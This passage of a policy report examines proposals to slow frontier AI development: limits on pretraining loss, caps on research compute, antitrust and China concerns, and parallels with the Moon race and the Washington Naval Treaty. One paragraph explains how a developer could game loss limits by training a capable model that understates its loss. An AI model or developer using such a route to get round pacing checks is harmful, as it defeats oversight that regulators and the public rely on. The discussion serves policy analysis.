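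Pachocki proposed that developers adopt "common limits" based on perplexity, a way of expressing pretraining loss, and on other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A limit on loss would also restrict gains from better methods, which a limit on the size of training runs would not. Developers would have less reason to spend on pretraining once they reached the limit, and reaching it would become cheaper as methods improved.

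In reply, Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. One is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so developers that limited only loss could keep racing on reinforcement learning and spend just as much. Pachocki also recognised this problem, which is one reason for including other measurements.

Developers might also cheat on limits to pre-training loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would understate its ability. They think loss limits would help but prefer other ways to slow development.

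One alternative is to limit how much compute goes to research. In an example from Dean and Larsen, a developer cuts capability research from 64% to 19% of its compute and raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%. They estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by about a year.

The developer in this example uses as many chips as before but has to sell 2.7 times as much service. If customers' price elasticity *ε* is constant, revenue changes by a factor of 2.7^(1−1/*ε*). It rises by about 64% when *ε* is 2, stays the same when *ε* is 1 and falls by 63% when *ε* is ½. In the last case, the developer would do better to leave some chips idle and order fewer the next year. An agreement to slow research would therefore make chip orders collapse only if customers wouldn't buy the freed compute at a profitable price.

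Developers also face legal obstacles to an agreement. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, quotes a leading AI company as saying it expects to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably do the same. The article argues that uncertainty about antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, discourages such cooperation, and that policymakers could offer clearer protection. Amodei also thinks some kinds of coordination would need government support. Gan points out that a limit on research differs from an agreement on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

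Another objection is that limits on American developers would help China. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. This would reduce China's gain from an American slowdown, but wouldn't stop Chinese companies from making their own discoveries.

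No agreement yet limits how fast any developer can move. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks that governments will probably try to impose limits in the near future, but that nobody has settled what pacing would mean in practice. If a limit took effect, it should show up in published breakdowns of compute before it showed up in chip orders. Anthropic expects its own figures to shift if developers coordinate on pacing.

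### Two races that ended

The race to the Moon ended when one side won, and a naval race after the First World War ended in a treaty. American spending fell by about half in both cases.

| American spending | Before the end | Year the race ended | Five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | $5.9 billion (1966) | $4.3 billion (1969) | $3.3 billion (1974) |
| Navy | $650 million (1921) | $477 million (1922) | $319 million (1927) |

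After inflation, NASA's spending fell by nearly two thirds between 1966 and 1974. It had already fallen by more than a third by 1969, the year of the first Moon landing. NASA had by then built most of the rockets and launch facilities it needed, and the Vietnam War was putting pressure on the federal budget. After the landing, NASA cancelled three planned missions, and the Soviet Union abandoned its own Moon rocket in 1974. NASA continued to spend billions of dollars a year, partly on developing the Space Shuttle.

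A developer that won the race to transformative AI would have much more reason to keep spending than NASA had after the Moon landing. The developer would have a product to sell and might have to defend its lead, whereas the Moon landing had no paying customers and nobody could take the achievement away.

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 is closer to what Amodei and Pachocki propose. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their total battleship tonnage and, with a few exceptions, to build no new battleships for ten years. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000. The United States stopped work on most of the battleships and battlecruisers it was building. Japan, whose navy had taken about a third of the national budget in 1921, cut its naval spending sharply.

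The treaty was only one reason the battleship race ended. American naval spending had been falling since the end of the war, and all five governments wanted to save money. The treaty gave each government a reason to expect that the others would stop building battleships too. They could check, because a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign observers could watch. A similar agreement on AI training would be harder to check, because a developer can train a better model in months, inside a data centre that looks the same from outside whatever its chips are doing.

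The Washington treaty also shifted part of the naval competition to cruisers. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit their number, and the naval powers began building cruisers of up to that size. Britain, Japan and the United States did not agree to limit their cruiser fleets until 1930. A limit on pretraining loss alone could similarly shift spending to reinforcement learning. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the treaty's limits expired two years later.
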